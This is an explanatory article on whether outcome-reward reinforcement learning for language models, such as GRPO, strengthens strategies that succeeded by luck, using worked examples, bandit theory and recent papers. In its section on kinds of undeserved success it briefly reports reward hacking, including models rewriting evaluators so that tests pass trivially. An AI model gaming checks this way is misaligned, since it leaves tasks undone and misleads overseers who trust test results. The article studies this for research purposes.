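# Does reinforcement learning on outcomes make AI models more certain of strategies that worked by coincidence?

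## Outcome rewards, confidence and success by coincidence

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it to improve mathematics, programming and other work whose results a computer can check. Much of this training uses an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final result passes the check. A model that reaches the right answer through an invalid derivation therefore gets the same reward as one that reaches it through a valid derivation. How thousands of such rewards affect the model's use of the invalid derivation is an empirical question. Training may make the model more likely to use it, more certain of it, and slower to drop it once it stops working. Alternatively, a sound method may replace it if the sound method passes the check more often.

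### How outcome training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) checks a model's outputs with a program or against a reference answer. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) contrasts it with training on human preferences. RLVR uses a rule-based verifier that compares each output with a reference and returns a number.

Training starts with a policy, the probabilities with which the model chooses its outputs in a given situation. For each problem, the training software samples a group of rollouts from the policy, each a complete attempt with reasoning and a final answer. Software then checks the results. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek lists a code executor, an answer matcher and a format checker among its tools for this step. A correct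 answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

The next step turns rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better a rollout scored than some baseline. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek later used for R1, the baseline is the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

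If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides by the group size when calculating the standard deviation, which gives √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing rollout then gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens (word pieces) in the two passing rollouts and lowers it for those in the other six. The GRPO objective, as *DAPO* (2025) sets it out, includes a clipping rule that removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a narrow band around its old value in one update. One lucky success moves the policy only a little, so a habit should take repeated rewards to form.

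Suppose one of the two passing rollouts contains a proper derivation and the other a guess. Both get +1.73. The advantage of a passing rollout is larger when fewer rollouts pass. It is +2.65 if the guess alone passes, but only +0.38 if seven of the eight pass. The strongest reinforcement per rollout therefore goes to a lone success on a hard problem, where luck arguably accounts for the largest share of successes. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the problem contributes no learning signal.

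An outcome reward also doesn't separate useful steps from useless ones within a rollout. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that the reward is zero at every step before the last, which makes it hard to work out which steps deserve credit (the credit assignment problem). The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who peer-reviewed DeepSeek's paper, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that tangents and dead ends on the way to a correct answer get rewarded along with the useful steps. The *DeepSeekMath* paper had warned that existing algorithms treat the reward signal as fully reliable, although nobody can guarantee that it is on very complex tasks.

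### Four kinds of undeserved success

Here, a success is coincidental if its cause would not carry over to other cases of the intended task. This definition covers at least four kinds of success.

The simplest way to succeed by coincidence is to guess. A model that picks blindly passes a quarter of the time with four options and a tenth of the time with ten. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) write the chance of a right answer after flawed reasoning as (1 − λ)s + λ/n. Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the model's systematic preference for the right option despite its bad reasoning, for instance because the other options are obviously wrong. Their experiments suggest that s matters more than n. Adding options had a limited effect on training. They also cut each question to two options, so that a blind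 guess passed half the time whichever wrong option they kept. Qwen2-7B then reached 47.0% test accuracy after training with the strongest wrong option, but only 39.9% with the weakest, which was easier to eliminate.

A method can also give the right answer to one problem by coincidence. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates "numerical coincidence" with the textbook case of cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Another of its examples is a solution that assumes without proof that a triangle is equilateral, in a problem whose maximum happens to occur at the equilateral triangle. A memorised answer also counts, since it works every time that problem comes up but on no other problem. Rollouts like these are flawed positives, meaning that the final answer is correct but at least one reasoning step is invalid.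 Some flawed positives aren't coincidences, because a sound method can contain a slip that doesn't affect the result.

A shortcut is a rule that relies on a feature correlated with success in training but irrelevant to the intended task. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting and markers of confidence among the features that learned reward models pick up as shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) shows a shortcut forming in the policy itself. Its experiments varied how often a cue in the prompt matched the type of task. When the cue matched in 80% or more of the training examples, the trained model made many spurious search calls on mathematics problems; at 70% and below, the effect largely disappeared. It is unknown whether that threshold holds for other cues or longer training.

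Reward hacking means earning the reward through a flaw in the check. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe it as improving a proxy reward by exploiting shortcuts instead of solving the task. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) study reward hacking in coding, where a model may rewrite the evaluator so that the tests pass trivially.

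| Kind of success | Same item again | Other training items | Intended task elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure chance | Passes at the guessing rate | Passes at the guessing rate | Succeeds at the guessing rate, if there is one |
| Method that fits one item | Passes | Usually fails | Usually fails |
| Shortcut | Usually passes | Usually passes | Fails where the correlation breaks |
| Reward hacking | Passes | Passes wherever the check has the flaw | Leaves the task undone |

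An exploit that passes every time is coincidental relative to the intended task, but it reliably earns the reward. A policy that shifts towards it has learned a real regularity of its training environment, though not the one the designers intended. A blind guess offers no such regularity, because the next guess is no more likely to pass than the last. An experiment in which a model learns a dependable exploit and keeps it is therefore good evidence about shortcuts, but little evidence about whether a model would keep giving an answer that was right once by luck.

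Papers often blur the distinctions in the table. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats reward hacking, shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization (learning a different aim from the one the designers intended) as names for one behaviour. Guo and colleagues classify random guessing as reward hacking, and Mang and colleagues do the same with correct answers that have unsound derivations. A finding about "reward hacking" can therefore concern any row of the table.

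### Pigeons and outcome bias

The suspicion that reward strengthens whatever happened to precede it is older than language models. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, described hungry pigeons that were fed at regular intervals regardless of what they did. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers agreed when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise about the cage, and another thrust its head into an upper corner. Skinner proposed that a bird happened to be doing something when food arrived, repeated it, and so was more likely to be doing it when food next arrived. One bird had developed a sideways hop, and after the food stopped it hopped more than 10,000 more times before the behaviour nearly disappeared.

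Later researchers disputed this reading. John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag re-ran the experiment in 1971 with detailed records of six pigeons. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, describes one bird that, for seven sessions, spent more than 90% of the last two seconds before food with its head in the food magazine. On Skinner's account that response should have grown stronger, but pecking at the wall abruptly replaced it, and the other five birds made a similar switch. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, review further studies in which different birds came to behave in much the same way, which looks more like the species' foraging behaviour than like accidents of timing. Similarly, a strange habit that appears in a language model after training may owe less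 to lucky rewards than to dispositions the model already had. Only a comparison with the model before training, or with one trained on a different reward, can separate the two explanations.

People make a related error when they let the outcome of a decision affect how they judge it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a physician's choice to go ahead with a heart operation that carried an 8% risk of death, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the decision and the odds were the same. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, replicated the effect with 692 participants, and found it even among people who said outcomes should not count.

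Baron and Hershey noted that outcomes are fair evidence in some cases, such as when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, or when a run of similar decisions lets one learn the odds. Outcome training resembles both situations, because the check does not depend on the reasoning and the model makes many attempts at similar problems. Rewarding outcomes is therefore not a mistake in itself, but it goes wrong when a reward is based on too few results, or when a correlation holds throughout the training set but not outside it.

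### Three meanings of confidence

Claims that training makes models "more confident" can refer to three different quantities.

One kind of confidence is the concentration of the policy, usually measured by policy entropy. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability widely and low when its choices are nearly fixed. A policy that splits evenly between two methods has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99% to 1% split has about 0.08 bits. A sharp fall in entropy during training is called entropy collapse, and it leaves little variation to explore. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximising expected reward can in practice put much of the probability on single outputs. The earlier *DeepSeekMath* results were consistent with this. Training raised accuracy by majority vote over several rollouts, but not Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K rollouts is correct. The model produced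 correct answers more consistently, but as measured by Pass@K, it could not solve more problems.

A model's stated confidence is the probability, reported in words or numbers, that its answer is right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of being right, so 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into confidence bands and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its number of answers. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and another 100 at 60%, and gets 60 right in each band, the gaps are 0.30 and 0, and the ECE is 0.15.

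The Brier score can be calculated for a single answer. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. If a model is right 60% of the time, its expected score is 0.24 when it reports 60% and 0.33 when it reports 90%.

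An ordinary outcome reward has no calibration term. MIT EECS says in *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that a correct guess earns the same reward as careful reasoning, and warns of models that claim to be 95% sure when they are right half the time. Some newer training methods therefore add a calibration term to the reward.

The remaining sense of confidence concerns what the model represents internally. A model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, may carry information about whether an answer is likely to be right, regardless of how confident its text sounds. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

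A model's choices can have zero entropy even when its stated confidence is low. Suppose a model always picks option B on four-option questions it cannot solve, and always reports 25% confidence. The entropy of its choice is zero because the choice never varies. If B is right a quarter of the time, its stated confidence is also perfectly calibrated.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry about coincidental success contains three claims, and evidence for one does little for the others.

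A single update does reinforce a coincidental success, as when the lucky rollout in the worked example got an advantage of +1.73. Over a whole run, the same method also produces failures, so it may not become more common on balance. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its expected advantage is about zero in a group whose mean reward is 0.25 and negative in a group with a higher mean. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports a warning sign from models that reason about images and text. After outcome training, they answered correctly more often, but only because correct answers with inconsistent reasoning became much more frequent. The share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning did not change. This result is an aggregate, so it doesn't show whether any particular lucky method became more common.

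To show that training makes a model more certain of a coincidental strategy, a study needs to measure the model's certainty about that strategy, in one of the three senses, before and after training. A fall in entropy is not enough, because entropy also falls when a policy settles on a sound method. A general rise in overconfidence is not enough either, because it isn't specific to the strategies that worked by coincidence.

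To show that such strategies become hard to undo, an experimenter has to change the conditions so that the strategy is no longer rewarded, then measure how much further training it takes to remove it, ideally compared with a strategy the model learned for good reasons. GRPO's formula gives one reason to expect removal to be slow. If a policy is so concentrated that all eight rollouts use the same method, and that method now fails, all eight rewards are zero. The advantages are then also zero, so training on that problem doesn't push the policy away from the failing method until a rollout tries something else and passes.

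## Proofs about early commitment in simple choice problems

A bandit is a decision problem with a few options, each with its own average reward, and nothing else to keep track of. Theorists study policy gradients on bandits because they can follow every probability exactly, which nobody can do for a language model. The policy usually gives each option a score (a logit) and picks it with probability proportional to the exponential of that score (the softmax rule). After each pick, the algorithm compares the reward with a baseline and adjusts the scores.

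### How a worthless option can win

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond variance reduction* that natural policy gradient can lock onto an option that never gives a reward. This algorithm rescales its updates so that they do not shrink as the policy becomes more certain. Proposition 1 concerns two options, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. If the step size is fixed and the baseline is fixed below zero, there is a positive probability that the algorithm picks the zero-reward option at every step, forever.

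The negative baseline is what causes this. If the baseline is −1, a reward of 0 has an advantage of +1, so every pick makes itself more likely whether it paid or not. Suppose the log-odds of the good option start at 0, which gives each option a probability of 0.50, and the step size is 0.5. Each time the algorithm picks the worthless option, the log-odds of the good one change by

step size × baseline ÷ current probability of the worthless option

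The first such pick changes them by 0.5 × (−1) ÷ 0.50 = −1, which lifts the worthless option's probability to 0.73. A second pick lifts it to 0.84 and a third to 0.91. Three such picks in a row happen 31% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities on without end gives a chance of about 24% that the algorithm never tries the good option at all. (The lower bound in Chung and colleagues' proposition is zero when the log-odds start at exactly 0, so it is no help in this case.)

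A Bayesian would instead lower the estimated success rate after each failure. With a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the estimate after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2).

| Failures in a row | Probability of picking the option again, natural gradient | The same, plain gradient | Bayesian estimate of its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
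| 1 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.20 |

The columns measure different things, since the probability of picking an option is not an estimate of how well it works. But some algorithms do choose using such estimates. One is Thompson sampling, which *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) contrasts with policy gradient. It keeps a posterior distribution over each option's reward, draws one value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest value. After three failures, and with the other option still untried, it would pick the worthless option 20% of the time. Policy gradient keeps only the scores, with no record of how often an option has succeeded or failed, so a probability of 0.91 may reflect only three early picks.

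Chung and colleagues also simulated the two-option problem, with 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that ended on the worthless option rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 removes the trap, because a failure then scores below the baseline and a success scores above it.

Their three-option example, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, is closer to a method that works by coincidence, because the second-best option does earn some reward. They used the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates, a standard goal in the field. When that baseline drops below 0.7, as it can, picking the second-best option reinforces it, and they proved that the policy can settle on that option permanently. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 prevents this, even though its updates are noisier. They call the first kind of behaviour committal and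 the second non-committal. They found the same pattern in a four-room maze with goals that had rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Lower baselines made the policy's entropy fall faster, and with the lowest one the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal.

### The committal rate

In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) measure this behaviour with the committal rate. It describes how fast the total probability of all other options shrinks when an algorithm happens to pick the same option at every step. The rate is the largest exponent α for which this probability, after t steps, shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α (strictly, the supremum of such exponents). If the probability shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite.

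They proved that an algorithm can be certain of reaching the best option only if its committal rate on every inferior option is at most 1. The threshold comes from how infinite sums behave. The chance of picking one option forever is the product of its probabilities at each step, and this product stays above zero only if the chances of picking something else at each step add up to a finite total. Chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, but 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite total, so in that case the algorithm is certain to try something else eventually.

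Natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate, while plain softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. Each plain-gradient update is proportional to the probability left on the other options, so updates shrink as the policy concentrates. That is why the plain-gradient column in the table reaches only 0.66. Chung and colleagues proved that plain policy gradient converges to the good option in their two-option problem, but in simulations with a negative baseline it could still stay near the worthless one for a long time.

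A low committal rate isn't sufficient either, since an algorithm that never updates has a rate of 0. Mei and colleagues also proved that, without outside information about which option is best, any algorithm that has a chance of converging faster than 1/t also has a chance of failing to find the best option. They regard popular algorithms such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), from which GRPO takes its clipping rule, as related to natural policy gradient, and they suggest that this relationship is why researchers often have to try several random seeds.

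The 2021 proofs assume that an option gives the same reward every time, so they leave out luck. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) allows noisy rewards and shows how luck can do harm. When an option with a below-average mean happens to return an above-average reward, the update raises that option's probability and lowers the policy's expected reward. To address this, the paper uses the policy's current average reward as the baseline and controls the step size. Natural policy gradient then makes progress on average and reaches the best option with probability 1. The baseline helps by making updates less aggressive rather than less noisy, since their variance is unbounded with or without it. However, the step-size rule in the proof depends on each option's true mean reward, which someone training a model does not know.

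The 2023 bandit paper by Mei and colleagues proves that plain softmax policy gradient converges to the best option without any such rule, given noisy rewards and a small constant step size. The updates themselves prevent any option's probability from falling faster than about 1/t, so the algorithm tries every option infinitely often. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant step size.

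These results apply to infinitely long runs. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, bounds the reward lost in a finite run, but only for step sizes below roughly the square of the smallest gap between the best option and the others, divided by the largest gap. If the best method passes 80% of the time and its rivals pass 75% and 30%, that limit is about 0.005, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The guarantee therefore covers the narrowest range of step sizes when an inferior method is nearly as good as the best one.

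Together, the results for plain policy gradient suggest that a method that passes less often than a sound alternative should eventually lose to it. They give less assurance about a shortcut that passes just as often, because the 2023 bandit proof assumes that no two options have the same mean reward.

### Why the trap does not transfer directly to GRPO

Chung and colleagues' proposition assumes a baseline below every reward. GRPO's baseline is the group mean, which can't be lower than the lowest reward in the group, so a failing rollout never gets a positive advantage. The policy doesn't change if all eight rollouts in a group pick the worthless option, and it moves towards the good option if the group is mixed. A run of failures that took the natural-gradient policy from 0.50 to 0.91 would therefore not have that effect under GRPO.

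d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, make the connection exact for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In a simplified model where each method has its own logit, its expected update is the plain gradient of the probability of passing, multiplied by (G − 1)/G for a group of G rollouts. With eight rollouts the factor is 7/8. The results on plain policy gradient are thus a closer guide to group-based training than the theorem about natural policy gradient, at least before clipping and other practical details come in.

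Early commitment can still happen in another way. When most rollouts fail, the group mean is low, so a mediocre method scores above it. Training keeps making that method more likely until the group mean reaches the method's pass rate. By then, a better method may be too rare to be sampled. If it has a probability of 0.1%, it appears in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight. The result depends on how much more often sound reasoning passes than luck does, and Wen and colleagues have proved a theorem about that condition.

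### Drift among methods that pass equally often

When two methods pass equally often, the reward favors neither. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that once every output passes, a policy that always uses one method gets the same reward as one that spreads its rollouts over many. The training dynamics then determine which of these policies results.

They compare those dynamics to a Pólya urn. In the simplest version, an urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises to 2/3. A few early reds can leave the urn mostly red permanently, although red was never better than blue.

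Sampling in GRPO is uneven in the same way. Suppose six of eight rollouts pass, and each passing rollout is equally likely to have used either of two methods. The passing rollouts split evenly only 31% of the time, so in most groups one method gets more reinforcement than the other. Lochab and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy environment with three correct outputs, where GRPO started from equal probabilities and concentrated on an arbitrary one of the three.

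The urn is a looser analogy than they suggest. After the first red draw, the share of red is 2/3, and its expected share after the next draw is also 2/3. An early lead therefore tends to persist but not to grow. Researchers disagree about whether a lead tends to grow under GRPO.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, conclude that GRPO does not favor one correct solution over another. In their analysis, it gives all correct solutions the same score, so their relative odds stay the same in expectation. But each batch of samples shifts the odds slightly, and nothing corrects these shifts, so they accumulate until one solution or a small set of them takes over. Smaller batches cause larger shifts. Population geneticists call this process neutral drift and use it to explain how a gene variant with no advantage can spread through a population by chance.

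Lochab and colleagues instead find that a lead grows on average, and d'Aliberti and colleagues find the same. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reaches this conclusion and describes a feedback loop in which the slightly more likely outcome gets the larger update even when the rewards are equal.

The results conflict because the analyses model the policy update differently. Suppose that 60% of rollouts use method A and pass, 30% use method B and pass, and 10% fail. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's model follows the natural gradient, which raises the logits of A and B by the same amount, so the odds stay at two to one. The other analyses use the plain gradient on independent logits. The gradient for a passing method is then its probability times the failure rate, which is 0.06 for A and 0.03 for B, so the odds of A over B increase.

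Under pure neutral drift, B's expected share of the passing rollouts never changes, so B takes over with probability one third. A always takes over under the plain gradient with very small steps. In both models, the method that takes over need not be the sounder one. The plain gradient also weakens as failures disappear, so a takeover may be slow once nearly every rollout passes.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) applies plain-gradient mathematics to whole policies instead of single outputs. It treats a model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies, and training adjusts the weights. The weights of policies with a lower training reward shrink toward zero. Among policies tied for the best reward, those that start with more weight grow faster. So if a sound policy and a shortcut both pass every training check, the one the untrained model favoured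 gains weight relative to the other, regardless of how they perform outside the training set.

A method that has become rare is hard to bring back. d'Aliberti and colleagues show that as a method's probability approaches zero, so do its chance of appearing in a group of sampled answers and its expected contribution to the update. A method with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups of eight. The same applies whether a shortcut has made a sound method rare or the reverse, and some newer algorithms keep rare successes in training for this reason. In experiments with the language model Qwen2.5-3B, d'Aliberti and colleagues found less variety among correct solutions after training in 14 of 15 comparisons. This fits the theory but does not settle which of the two mathematical models is right.

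### When the model's own majority is the reward

Self-reinforcement is purest when nothing outside the model checks its answers, as in label-free training. The software samples several answers to a problem, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the rollouts that agree with it. An answer can then earn reward because the model already tends to give it.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works this out for a problem with two possible answers and three samples per update. If p is the probability of the first answer, the average push on its log-odds is proportional to

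p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

At p = 0.6 this is +0.048, and at p = 0.4 it is −0.048. It is zero at 0.5, where chance decides which answer the policy moves towards first. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. Training moves the policy towards the majority answer, and this effect shrinks towards zero as the policy becomes certain.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove a similar result for problems with more than two answers. They study a reward for agreeing with another sample, together with an exploration term that pulls the policy towards equal probabilities. If this term is weak, almost every starting policy ends up committed to the answer that was most likely at the outset, right or wrong. A stronger term can stop the other answers from disappearing, but it treats all answers the same and so preserves their order of probability. If a wrong answer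 is the most likely at the outset, it therefore remains the most likely.

Here the policy grows more certain without receiving any evidence about the answer. With an outcome reward based on a real check, a wrong answer that fails the check gets no credit for being popular. But the two cases are still similar among methods that pass, because the check can't distinguish good ones from bad, and how often the policy practises each one depends on how likely it already is to use it.

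### From one problem to many

Most of these proofs treat a single problem with a fixed list of options, each with its own adjustable score. d'Aliberti and colleagues say their version omits clipping, penalties for moving away from a reference model, the effects of finite steps, the optimiser, and parameters shared between methods. The last omission matters most, because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update after one success can change what the model does on thousands of other problems.

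*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) begins to fill this gap by proving convergence to the best option when options share parameters, provided the features describing them meet certain conditions. The proof covers only one bandit at a time.

Ding models many problems in the label-free setting, each with its own parameter and all sharing one more, which might represent a preferred format or a favourite number. With N problems, each private parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared one receives signal from every problem. A larger training set therefore gives a shared bias more time to grow before the answers to individual problems settle. Above a critical number of problems, all the answers collapse to the same one. This would explain an earlier result, cited by Ding, in which label-free training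 was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Forecasts of which runs would collapse were poorly calibrated, partly because the links between problems changed during training.

When the reward depends on a correct answer, learning that carries over between questions could also work against a coincidental success. Suppose a model earns a reward for a lucky guess of B on a four-option question. If the update makes B more likely on every such question, wrong answers on the others will make it less likely again. If the update makes B more likely only on that question, no other question will correct it. The bandit proofs can't show which of these happens in a language model, because they cover only one question.

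## When group-based training favours sound reasoning over luck

A lucky derivation and a sound one earn the same reward when they pass, but the sound one should pass more often. Wen and colleagues' theorem, which is based on that difference, is the best theoretical reason to expect outcome training to reduce a model's reliance on luck. This reasoning holds up well when groups are small, but it is much weaker when a coincidence works every time the same problem comes up.

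### Why luck loses on average

Suppose that a share p of the rollouts on some problem use sound reasoning, which Wen and colleagues define as logically accurate and complete. Sound rollouts reach the right answer with probability α and unsound ones with probability β. The theorem assumes that α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues call this logical coherence, and they expect it to hold because pre-training has already taught the model which arguments tend to lead to right answers. They also assume a group so large that its mean and standard deviation match the true values. The mean reward is then

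μ = pα + (1 − p)β

A sound rollout has an expected advantage of (α − μ)/σ and an unsound one (β − μ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Substituting for μ gives

sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound: −p(α − β)/σ

If α exceeds β, the advantage is positive for sound reasoning and negative for unsound reasoning, so training shifts probability towards sound reasoning even though the reasoning itself is never checked.

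If a model reasons soundly in 10% of its rollouts, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the mean reward is 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, and σ is √(0.27 × 0.73) ≈ 0.444. The expected advantage is then about +1.42 for sound reasoning and −0.16 for unsound reasoning.

Two thirds of the successes in this example are lucky, and each gets the same +1.64 as a sound success. Training still discourages unsound reasoning on average, because four in five unsound rollouts fail and get −0.61 each, which makes the average 0.2 × 1.64 − 0.8 × 0.61 ≈ −0.16. So the theorem can hold even when training constantly rewards luck, as long as the penalties for unsound reasoning outweigh the rewards.

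In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach the same formula by studying checkers that make mistakes. They rate a checker by how often it passes good solutions minus how often it passes bad ones. If we treat the answer check as an imperfect test of the reasoning, that difference is α − β, or 0.7 in the example. In their model, bad solutions die out if the difference is positive and take over if it is negative. A smaller positive difference only slows learning. At 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. When they corrupted the rewards of Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks, accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell according to the sign of the difference.

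Their model also implies that, as bad solutions disappear, the remaining probability spreads evenly across the different bad methods instead of settling on one lucky trick. This assumes that every bad method is equally likely to fool the checker.

### Groups of eight

Real groups are small, and many contain no sound attempt. With eight rollouts and a sound share of 0.1, the probability of such a group is 0.9⁸, or 43%. It changes the policy only if some of its rollouts pass and others fail, which happens in 83% of these groups. About 36% of all groups can therefore reinforce only lucky successes, because they contain both passes and failures but no sound attempt.

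| Rollouts per group | Groups with no sound attempt | Groups that reinforce only luck |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 26% |
| 4 | 66% | 39% |
| 8 | 43% | 36% |
| 16 | 19% | 18% |
| 32 | 3% | 3% |

The last column is highest for medium-sized groups. Very small groups often have identical rewards and so produce no update, while large ones usually include a sound attempt. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) proves a general formula for the chance that a group has mixed results but no success from some rare type of correct solution, and this chance also peaks at medium group sizes. In the example, the formula gives 39% for groups of eight, slightly more than 36% because it also counts groups whose sound attempts all failed. The paper also shows that correct solutions missing from a group can lose probability even while the total probability of a correct answer rises.

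Yet small groups don't reverse the average direction of training. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, for pass-or-fail rewards and any group size, the average GRPO update performs gradient ascent on a function that increases with the probability of a correct answer. In the example with eight rollouts, the exact expected advantages are +1.26 for sound reasoning and −0.14 for unsound reasoning, only slightly smaller than in the theorem. The direction holds because advantages within a group sum to zero. A group that contains only unsound rollouts moves probability from the unsound methods that failed to those that passed, but gives unsound reasoning as a whole no advantage.

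The large-group assumption therefore matters less for the direction of training than for how reliably a particular run follows it. Rad and colleagues estimate that random deviations shrink with the square root of the group size, so going from eight rollouts to 32 halves them. If the sound share is 1% instead of 10%, about 77% of groups of eight reinforce only lucky methods, and training can select among those methods for a long time before there are many sound successes to reinforce.

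Small groups weaken the reinforcement of rare successes. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased (2026)* shows that with two to eight rollouts, the estimated advantage is usually too low on hard problems and too high on easy ones. Suppose a problem has a true pass rate of 1% and one rollout in a group of eight passes. That rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, as any lone success in a group of eight would, but using the true mean and standard deviation would give it +9.95. The lower estimate limits the effect of a single success equally whether it came from luck or sound reasoning.

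### A coincidence that repeats

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, but it gives the correct answer, 1/4, every time. A blind guess would sometimes fail, and a model that reduces the fraction properly may occasionally make a mistake, so on this problem the invalid method can have a higher pass rate than sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that logical coherence can fail in this way. A bias left over from pre-training may happen to produce the right answer, and training may then reinforce it.

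The trouble can start even when α is well above β, because β is an average over all unsound methods. Suppose that 10% of rollouts cancel digits and always pass, while another 80% use other unsound methods and pass only a tenth of the time. β is still 0.2 and the mean reward is still 0.27, so the theorem applies as before.

| Method | Share of rollouts | Pass rate | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
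| Sound reasoning | 10% | 90% | +1.42 |
| Cancelling digits | 10% | 100% | +1.64 |
| Other unsound reasoning | 80% | 10% | −0.38 |

Unsound reasoning as a whole has a negative advantage, as the theorem predicts, but cancelling, the coincidental method, has the largest advantage of any method. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as spurious correlations weaken. Here it would rise, because cancelling displaces the other unsound methods. Once cancelling makes up eight ninths of the unsound rollouts, β reaches 0.9 and the theorem no longer predicts that sound reasoning will grow.

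Exposing the error requires testing other fractions, because more rollouts on 16/64 can't reveal it. There are 360 proper fractions of two-digit numbers without zeros in which the numerator's second digit matches the denominator's first. Cancelling the shared digit gives the correct value for only four of them (16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98), a pass rate of 1.1%. It turns 13/34 into 1/4, for example, when the true value is about 0.38.

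A small training set may contain no problem where a coincidental method fails. Training on the same set repeatedly doesn't help, since each pass rewards the method again without testing it on anything new. A large set can have the same weakness if it is narrow, for instance if its thousands of problems all come from a template in which the coincidence always holds.

Even a varied set helps only under two conditions. First, at least one rollout on the other fractions has to pass, or those fractions produce no update. Second, what the model learns about cancelling on one fraction has to carry over to the others. If it learns to cancel only when it sees 16/64, failures on 13/34 will not correct that. The damage is then limited to 16/64, where the model has in effect memorised the answer.

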